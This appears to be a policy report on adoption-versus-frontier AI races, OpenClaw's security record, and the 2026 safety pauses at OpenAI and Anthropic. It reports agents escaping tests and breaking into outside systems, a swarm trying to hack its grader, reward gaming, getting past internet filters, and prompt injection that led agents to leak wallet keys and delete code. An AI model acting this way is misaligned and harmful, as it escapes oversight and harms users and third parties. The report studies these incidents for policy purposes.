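India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion). About 44 percent went to computing capacity and 19 percent to a center that develops Indian models. Applications and skills, which bear most directly on adoption, together received about 15 percent, and "safe and trusted AI" received 0.2 percent. Computing capacity also helps ordinary companies use AI, so the split doesn't prove that India puts invention first. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint".

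South Korea wants to be one of the world's three leading AI powers. President Lee Jae-myung's 2026 budget proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI, with 2.6 trillion to spread its use through industry, daily life and public services and 7.5 trillion for talent and infrastructure. His government also chose groups of companies to build national models. A law with safety duties for the largest models took effect in January 2026, but the government put off fines for at least a year.

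The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its strategy for 2031 aims to bring AI into government services and priority industries. The country now has the highest rate of AI use in Microsoft's figures. It also wants to build AI, and a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi has published its own Falcon models since 2023.

### Does America invent while China deploys?

People often say that the United States is rushing to invent AI while China works over the long term to adopt it. Company spending supports this. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, much of it in the hope of reaching AGI. Chinese companies talk less about AGI and compete more on efficient models, free models that anyone can build on, and robots, cars and phones that use AI.

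The government texts support the contrast less well. The American ones identify slow adoption as the bottleneck, and the Chinese ones call for breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs. By December 2026, more than 30 percent of China's large industrial firms were using AI, according to 24 Chasa, and the industry ministry said it would now concentrate on key technologies such as high-performance chips and fundamental algorithms. Neither America's Action Plan nor China's "AI Plus" sets aside a sum of money, so the difference in spending reflects what companies can raise as much as what governments want.

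China's approach may also reflect what it can buy. Brookings attributes the approach partly to policy and partly to American export controls and tighter finances. If policy is the cause, China would keep its approach even with plenty of chips, whereas if scarcity is the cause, it would spend more on frontier AI as soon as it could.

One small test of this came after the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that cared only about rapid adoption would have bought as many chips as possible to serve more users. Beijing gave up some adoption now so that it could make its own chips later. This suggests it wants more than wide use, though it may simply fear that Washington will cut off the supply.

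### What a focus on adoption has changed

All of these governments kept their frontier ambitions when they made adoption a goal, and some now treat adoption as a second race.

The focus on adoption affects safety policy in different ways. Trump rescinded Biden's order six months before the White House named adoption as the bottleneck, so the new view of adoption didn't cause that change. At the Pentagon, the belief that adoption decides the contest supports weaker checks. But the White House also said that missing risk standards hold back hospitals and other users. This is a reason to set such standards, and it fits Ding's argument that sensible rules help a technology spread. Where adoption depends on the trust of patients and customers, a government has a reason to make AI safer. That reason is weaker in an army, which can order its staff to use a system they don't trust.

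This record is a weak test of the diffusion argument, which predicts more restraint only from a government that thinks it would gain little from being first at the frontier. These governments think adoption is important, but that doesn't mean they expect little from the frontier. A proper test would need a government that cut its spending on frontier models, or accepted a limit on them, because it expected little from being first, and none of the five has done so.

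### Can talk of a race create one?

Arbel and Tokson argue that belief in an AI race can produce one, and they call such a self-fulfilling belief a "hyperstition". It works through the *security dilemma*, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival sees this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of race rhetoric. They argued that even if nobody is racing yet, talk of winning and losing makes it harder to discuss risks carefully and encourages developers to cut corners. They wanted governments to present AI as a shared project. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American claims of such an effort could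 help bring one about.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Both conditions may hold for AI. Hacking favors the attacker, and the same data center can serve hospitals or the army. Racing to adopt AI rather than to invent it would not remove the second problem, since a rival's widespread use of AI is just as ambiguous. If each side tracks the other's military adoption, it will see every gain as a threat.

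One could reply that the United States and China would compete whatever their leaders said. They are military rivals, their companies sell to the same customers, and China announced in 2017 that it aimed to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, years before the American plan. Arbel and Tokson partly agree, since they expect normal competition to continue without the race talk. But they blame the talk for adding pressure and for giving companies that neglect safety an excuse.

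The documents suggest that the two countries' actions affect each other more than their words do. The State Council published "AI Plus" weeks after the White House announced a race for dominance, but the plan didn't declare a race in return. Export controls have had a more visible effect. When Washington tightened them in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China was already building its own chips to depend less on American ones.

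Race talk probably has more influence inside the United States, where politicians use it against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it without burdening developers with European-style rules. Lobbyists also cited competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the ban.

### The US–China dialogue

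If the two governments mistake each other's intentions, talking might help. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of incidents such as security threats. Bessent said they would call the arrangement the US-China AI dialogue, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Later that week, Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed on a safety channel, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still called it AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel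 for governing it.

An incident channel deals with one part of the security dilemma. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could stop it from retaliating. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither step requires slowing down, so a government could take both and still believe that the frontier prize is enormous. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, a reason that conflicts with the diffusion view.

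The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that American companies still had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, gave a broader account in which Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control.

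No written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, which is also Hegseth's aim. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. They haven't defined a major operation or said how much a person has to do. A general is involved in the decision whether they take ten minutes to approve 200 targets chosen by software or spend a day on each one.

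## Deployment records: the safety risks of racing to adopt

An adoption race would take place in hospitals, banks and government offices instead of AI laboratories. There are good reasons to expect it to be safer than a race to the frontier, but early deployments of AI agents show that it has its own dangers.

### Why adopters have reasons to be careful

More than one country can win an adoption race. If hospitals in two countries both use AI to read scans, both treat patients sooner, and neither loses its gains when the other catches up. The race also has no finish line, so a latecomer loses only the benefits it would have had in the months it waited, and it can learn from the mistakes of those who went first.

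Adopters also pay for many of their own accidents. Suppose an AI system would save a hospital $2 million a year, and six months of testing would lower the chance of a $20 million accident by 10 percentage points. Waiting costs the hospital $1 million and saves it $2 million on average, so it should run the tests. But if patients and other hospitals bear 60 percent of the cost of an accident, testing saves the hospital only $0.8 million, so it does better to skip them. Liability rules that make the hospital pay for all the harm would restore its reason to wait.

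Competition for customers also weakens the incentive to be careful. In the race model by Han and colleagues, careless developers could win customers from careful ones even when there was no final prize. Arbel and Tokson describe a trade-off in delegating work to AI agents, between the time it saves and the risk of leaving the work unsupervised. In a race, they expect people to delegate too much, because agents work faster than anyone can check them. Until an agent pays the wrong person, a company that has an employee approve every payment looks slow next to one that doesn't.

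### Accidents that spread

Some accidents harm people who had no say in adopting the AI. A hacker who takes over a poorly secured agent can read its owner's email and write to everyone in the address book. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that escaped from a test broke into another company, Hugging Face.

A less obvious risk is that organisations relying on the same few models can all fail at once. Suppose 100 banks use 100 different AI systems to approve payments, and each system has a 1 percent chance of failing in any week. On average one bank fails each week, and the others can handle its customers. If all 100 use the same system, they all fail together about once every two years. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so none has a reason to choose a different system, although the country is much worse off when they share one. This is a hazard externality even if every bank tests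 its own system carefully.

### Accidents with military software

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) studies how software contributed to three American military accidents.

| Accident | What happened | Deaths | Problem with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for a fighter | 290 | The display didn't show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
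| Patriot missiles, 2003 | Missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq | 3 | The system had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | A destroyer turned into the path of an oil tanker | 10 | The controls left the crew confused about who was steering |

Ding chose these accidents because other scholars use them to support rival explanations, either that accidents in very complex systems are inevitable or that badly trained crews cause them. He worked from official investigations, newly declassified documents, an archived online forum on computer risks, and interviews with contractors and military officials. He studied only American cases, partly because he had better access to people and records in the United States.

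He blames the way the military buys software. A contractor agrees on the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system, and the people who will operate it see it only near the end, when changes cost too much. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the Vincennes's combat system, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without that feature, the crew had to compare readings and do the arithmetic in the middle of a battle.

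These accidents are weak evidence against speed. The contractor won the main contract for the Vincennes's system 19 years before the ship shot down the airliner, and the Navy announced the contract for the McCain's navigation system nine years before the collision. The one success among Ding's cases came from a faster process. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights for more than 120,000 people with software that its own programmers had developed in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours. Ding cautions that this was a single mission. He also has no count of slowly developed systems that never caused an accident, so we can't tell from his cases how much slow development raises the risk.

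If Ding is right, a delay makes a system safer only if its developers use the time to learn from the people who will operate it. The Pentagon's order to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their release leaves little time for this, and soldiers have no part in designing those models. Ding also warns that adapting off-the-shelf software in response to operators' reports may cost too much.

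### Subsidies and warnings for the same agent

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, connects to email, calendars and other programs, and uses whichever AI model the user picks. In early 2026 it became a craze in China, where officials promoted it and warned against it in the same week.

| Date in 2026 | Promotion | Warning |
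|---|---|---|
| February 5 | | The industry ministry says that some installations are highly vulnerable to attacks and leaks |
| March 6 | Engineers from the technology company Tencent install OpenClaw for a crowd of nearly 1,000 in Shenzhen | |
| March 7 | Shenzhen's Longgang district proposes grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | |
| March 9 | A high-tech zone in Wuxi proposes support of up to 5 million yuan | |
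| March 10 | | The national cyber emergency team says that attackers could take full control of the agent |
| March 11 | | The ministry's vulnerability database publishes "six dos and six don'ts" |

The state newspaper Global Times is the source for the February alert, and Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) and *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) are the sources for the March warnings. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that Longgang presented its grants as part of an "AI plus" plan, the same label as the national program. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the authorities had also warned government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on work devices.

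Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counts six districts that announced nearly identical packages that month, with free installation, subsidized computing and programs for one-person companies. Beijing and Shanghai offered no such incentives. The districts were competing with each other for start-ups, so this small adoption race did not depend on a foreign rival. A district that attracts a start-up gains jobs and taxes, while users nationwide bear the risk of leaked data. National agencies have to deal with the leaks, which may be why the warnings came from them.

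The two policies don't necessarily contradict each other, since a government can both promote cars and require seat belts. Shenzhen's Futian district used a modified OpenClaw in its own offices. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the agent reviews seven types of documents for health permits within minutes, while applicants used to wait up to a working day. The agent runs on the government's own network and gives staff an opinion to consider. But the national warnings about OpenClaw's default settings came after thousands of people had installed it.

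The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a stricter policy that followed in May 2026 and names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

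### How much harm have agents done?

The Chinese cyber emergency team cited past cases of operating errors, malicious add-ons and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. Gordon reports that OpenClaw agents have uploaded financial data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets after such attacks, and that others have deleted emails and collections of code.

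*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) collects problems that users reported. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats published counts of OpenClaw installations that anyone can reach over the internet. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) includes test attacks on QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw.

| Study | Where the cases come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
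| *Then there is prompt injection* | More than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security reports on GitHub | 162 posts and 180 reports described real security concerns |
| *ASTELD* | Counts by other organizations | More than 500,000 reachable installations, of which over 15,000 had known flaws that let an attacker run programs on them |
| *A Systematic Security Evaluation* | 205 test attacks | 113 succeeded (55%) |

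None of these numbers measures how many users were harmed. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, and the small share of posts the researchers kept reflects what people talk about on those forums. The 15,000 vulnerable installations are about 3 percent of the total, if the counts cover the same machines, but an attacker could do a lot of damage with a small part of them. The test attacks succeeded most often at the steps a thief needs. About 86 percent of attempts to steal passwords and similar credentials worked, as did 80 percent of attempts to send data out.

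The researchers matched the 342 posts and reports to 59 kinds of weakness in a standard catalog of software flaws, and concluded that no single type of fix would make OpenClaw secure. An official list of six dos and six don'ts can help, but it leaves much of the work of securing the software to users who may not know what a default setting is.

Public records probably miss many cases. The incident monitor behind OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026) works from news reports, so it misses anything journalists don't hear about. It calls an event an incident if it has caused harm and a hazard if it plausibly could. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and that the United States has no comprehensive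 federal requirement to disclose them. The evidence shows that people installed insecure agents in large numbers, but not how much damage the agents did or whether the subsidies made it worse.

### How adoption pays for the frontier

OpenClaw needs a model from an AI company, so every installation creates demand for one. Gordon describes the craze as good news for Chinese AI developers. Shares in MiniMax, whose models OpenClaw users can choose, rose 27 percent in less than a week. If adoption brings AI companies more money and they spend it on better models, an adoption race will speed up the frontier race that the diffusion view was supposed to calm.

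MiniMax's accounts show how far this had gone by 2025. The company's revenue was $79 million, up 159 percent from the year before, and it spent $252 million on research and development. Even if serving customers had cost nothing, revenue would have covered less than a third of that spending. Investors paid for the rest because they expected more customers later, so adoption has so far helped the company's research mainly by encouraging investors. At the same rate of growth, revenue would pass $252 million within two years, though research costs are likely to grow too.

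Other effects work against this feedback. Companies can't use the same chips to serve users and do research at the same time. Many customers also don't need the best model. Brookings describes Chinese companies that give their models away and charge for help using them, a business that depends less on being first at the frontier.

Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few network effects, meaning a product doesn't become much more useful as more people use it. Customers can therefore switch easily to a cheaper or better model. Easy switching keeps profits low, which leaves less money for research, but a company with demanding customers, such as programmers, also has to keep improving its model or lose them.

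The kind of adoption a government pays for therefore matters. When a district subsidizes computing, some of the money goes to companies that sell AI models and cloud services. Less goes to frontier AI development if the district pays to train hospital staff or redesign a factory's work. Ding's theory supports the second kind of spending anyway.

### Does trust speed adoption?

People may avoid tools they don't trust. If so, sensible safety rules help a technology spread, as Ding argues, and countries racing to adopt AI could benefit from being careful.

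The OpenClaw episode gives the idea some support. Security concerns limited the agent's popularity in the West, according to Gordon, and in China they kept many potential users in government agencies and state-owned companies from adopting it. Engineers who charged 500 yuan ($72) to install OpenClaw also offered to remove it for customers who changed their minds.

Something similar happened in the military accidents Ding studied. Sailors on the McCain regularly switched off the touch screen because they feared changing the ship's course by accident. On the Vincennes, according to a *Newsweek* investigation, the officer in charge of tactics was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. The Navy had installed both systems, so a survey of adoption would have counted them, but the crews used them less than the designers intended, partly because the systems were confusing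 or unreliable. In the terms of the diffusion view, poor design reduced the intensity of use.

On the other hand, the crowd in Shenzhen lined up a month after the industry ministry's first alert. Many people will try a new tool before they know whether it is safe, so a country can gain users quickly without earning much trust. Keeping those users may be harder. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reported that by September the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China, despite having a quarter of its population. American caution evidently didn't prevent wide use. But the Chinese craze might have faded for many reasons, and an installation on an American server can belong to someone in another country.

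These examples are consistent with the claim that trust speeds adoption, especially in organizations that are held accountable for their mistakes, but they don't show how strong the effect is. Measuring it would require comparing AI use over several years in similar firms or regions under stricter and looser safety rules.

### Losing influence without an accident

Trust doesn't protect against every danger of rapid adoption. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

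Their argument begins with why governments and markets serve people at all. People can deliberately influence them through votes, boycotts and strikes. Companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. About 60 percent of American output goes to paying workers, whose spending helps determine what the economy produces. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would depend much less on ordinary people and would have less reason to give them what they want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on citizens because they don't need their taxes.

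Competition pushes institutions in this direction, even if nobody intends the result. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Suppose firms that let AI make their main decisions grow by 5 percent a year, firms that keep people in charge grow by 2 percent, and each group starts with half of an economy's output. The firms that keep people in charge would produce 36 percent of the total after 20 years and 19 percent after 50, even if no firm changed its policy.

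The reasons for care in an ordinary adoption race don't apply here, because nothing goes wrong along the way. Each step may bring cheaper goods, faster permits or less crime. More reliable AI could even speed up the process, since people hand more decisions to systems they trust.

The obvious remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who lost their jobs, those people depend on a state that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

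Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition, but in the past people have organized against technologies, fought over them and changed their course. He also thinks people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, and people who expect to lose their influence to AI may likewise resist long before they lose it. He therefore expects sudden social conflict more than a smooth decline.

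The objection weakens the claim that this outcome is likely, but it doesn't remove the mechanism. People can resist most effectively while others still need them. A strike threatens a company that can't run without its workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this power once AI can do the same jobs. Slow diffusion would leave more time to notice the change and respond, but an adoption race would shorten that time.

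Kulveit and colleagues argue from theory and do not measure lost influence. They suggest measures such as AI's share of national output (counted separately from labor and capital), the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. Governments racing to adopt AI currently track other things. China's 70 percent target and the Pentagon's monthly deployment reports would show how far and how fast AI has spread, but not how many decisions people still make.

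## Cases of restraint: what pauses and safety rules have cost

If the diffusion view is right, a country that slows down for safety should lose little. The best direct evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI companies, stopped parts of their work several times, mostly after their models attacked outside computer systems.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had slowed down before that summer's incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze its environments for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for about a month. Staff found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments. About 150 product engineers moved to security and related work that spring, and product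 teams stopped developing most new features.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed some of its members for the group and tried to hack the program that graded it. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during tests. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

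OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Anthropic said in mid-August that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

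OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past internet filters and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope.

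Anthropic announced the latest delay on November 30. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Small-scale research continued, and dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and similar work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

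### What the pauses cost

| Restraint | Length | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds Mythos back from general release | February to June | Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Astra still came out in early September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 by late November |
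| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | None yet |

The largest loss either company has claimed is in Amodei's remark about Mythos, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Yet in mid-September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Anthropic could also use Mythos itself and share it with selected partners while the public waited, so it gave up sales more than research.

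The pauses hardly interrupted releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, which the newsletter writer thezvi mentions in *AI #196*, came out at most two months after the planned date for GPT-6.1. But OpenAI may have trained much of Astra 6.2 before the September pause, so we can't tell from its release date how much research the company lost.

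Google took the opportunity to advance while OpenAI and Anthropic held back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and November 18, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost customers to Google, their restraint hurt them but not the United States, because Google is also American.

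Neither company has published an estimate of lost revenue. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing documents that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. But its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November announcement (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). The rise is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

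Some safety measures continue to slow work after a pause ends. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to research, and that monitoring models uses about 20 percent as much computation as the work it monitors. If a company monitored a quarter of its computing, it would need about 5 percent more computing to do the same work. Over a year, that might set the company back more than a two-week pause of one kind of training.

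### What short pauses by leaders cannot show

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down during the same weeks of the summer, so neither lost much ground to the other. A company that stopped alone might have lost more. Each company also chose which work to stop and when, and presumably avoided the pauses that would have hurt it most.

The cost of the November delay will appear only when Anthropic's next model comes out later than it otherwise would have. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one. The writer still believes some delay occurred, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could settle such questions, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

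The length of a delay also matters relative to the lead. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up 12 to 23 percent of such a lead, but about 70 percent of a two-month lead, the shortest estimate from the benchmark comparisons. The experience of 2026 therefore supports the claim that leaders can withstand pauses of a few weeks, but it doesn't show what happens when a pause lasts longer than the lead.

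### Has regulation set countries back?

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that regulating AI would not set America back in its competition with China. They reasoned that Chinese language models trailed American ones by years, that their developers depended heavily on American research, and that China was already regulating its own companies.

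The first reason is out of date, but regulation can't have caused the gap to shrink, because the United States had no federal law limiting frontier development at the time. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security review before offering most chatbots to the public, and its developers still caught up. So a country can regulate and still gain on the leader, though the Chinese rules mainly control the content chatbots give the public and don't limit training.

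No leading country has restricted frontier development while its rival didn't, which is the test that would settle the question. Evidence from Europe concerns older or lighter rules. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 show a much larger share of people using AI in France and Spain than in the United States, so European Union law hasn't kept people from adopting it. But the strictest part of that law has yet to apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the law's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

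The EU's privacy law has a longer and less encouraging record. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Rules can therefore substantially reduce the supply of new products. On the diffusion view, this matters more than a delay at the frontier, because ordinary companies need those products to use a technology.

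A law that covered only frontier developers would avoid most of that damage, because it would leave alone the hospitals and small software companies that use their models. Tech Trenches objects that it would favor companies already at the frontier, which can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than newcomers can. That would hurt competition, but in the race models, having fewer competitors also reduces the danger.

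### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

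His plan has three steps:

1. Frontier companies give independent evaluators the access an employee would have, so that outsiders can check their promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

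In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law instead. Among other things, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days, under the voluntary rule, add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, under the proposed law, add up to between 12 and 18 months, roughly the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". Even these figures overstate the delay, since a company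 can keep doing research with its older models while it waits.

Other critics doubt that the companies will do what they promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Tech Trenches compares Amodei's essay with a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October. The draft would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to remain free to go further.

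### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company committed to four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and use, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure problems get fixed.

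The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe how to test, so each company can choose an auditor and tests that suit it. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it leaves race pressure unchanged. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The United States therefore gives up very little under the accord, but the accord is also weak evidence of what the country would lose under stronger restraint.

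### Would slowing hand the lead to China?

Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China, the state newspaper Global Times saw the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Amodei shares part of Trump's worry. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wants to prevent this by restricting chip sales and stopping model theft and distillation. These measures are meant to slow China along with the United States, which makes his plan an unpromising start for an agreement between them.

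In his newsletter ChinAI, Ding questions the urgency, noting that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, whereas a later Anthropic paper on competition with China looks to 2028. If the decisive moment keeps moving later, governments have less reason to give up safety for the sake of the next two years. But such AI could still arrive later than forecast, and the evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is newer than Ding's original objection.

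In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given that factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

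mtslive's *America First* suggests that, because followers learn from leaders, coordination among American companies alone could slow the frontier and still preserve their lead, but calls this speculation. The objection about China is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, and weak against a delay of a few weeks or a rule that China also accepts.

### Working out the cost of a delay

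A rough calculation with invented inputs shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose AI adds 1 percent a year to national output, 30 percent of this gain depends on having the newest models, and a safety rule delays those models by six months.

Loss = 1% × 0.5 years × 0.3 = 0.15% of output

In a $30 trillion economy, that is $45 billion a year until the country catches up. A six-week delay causes a loss of about 0.035 percent, or $10 billion a year. If only one company delays, the national loss is smaller still, because customers can buy a competitor's model. The diffusion view implies that the 30 percent figure is small, since most firms take years to make use of any model.

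Suppose the delay also adds a small probability that a rival gains a decisive advantage, which would be as bad for the country as losing half its output. The expected loss from this is that probability times 50 percent of output.

| Added chance of losing a decisive advantage | Expected loss from this | Total expected loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 25% |
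| 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.30% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.65% | 77% |
| 5% | 2.50% | 2.65% | 94% |

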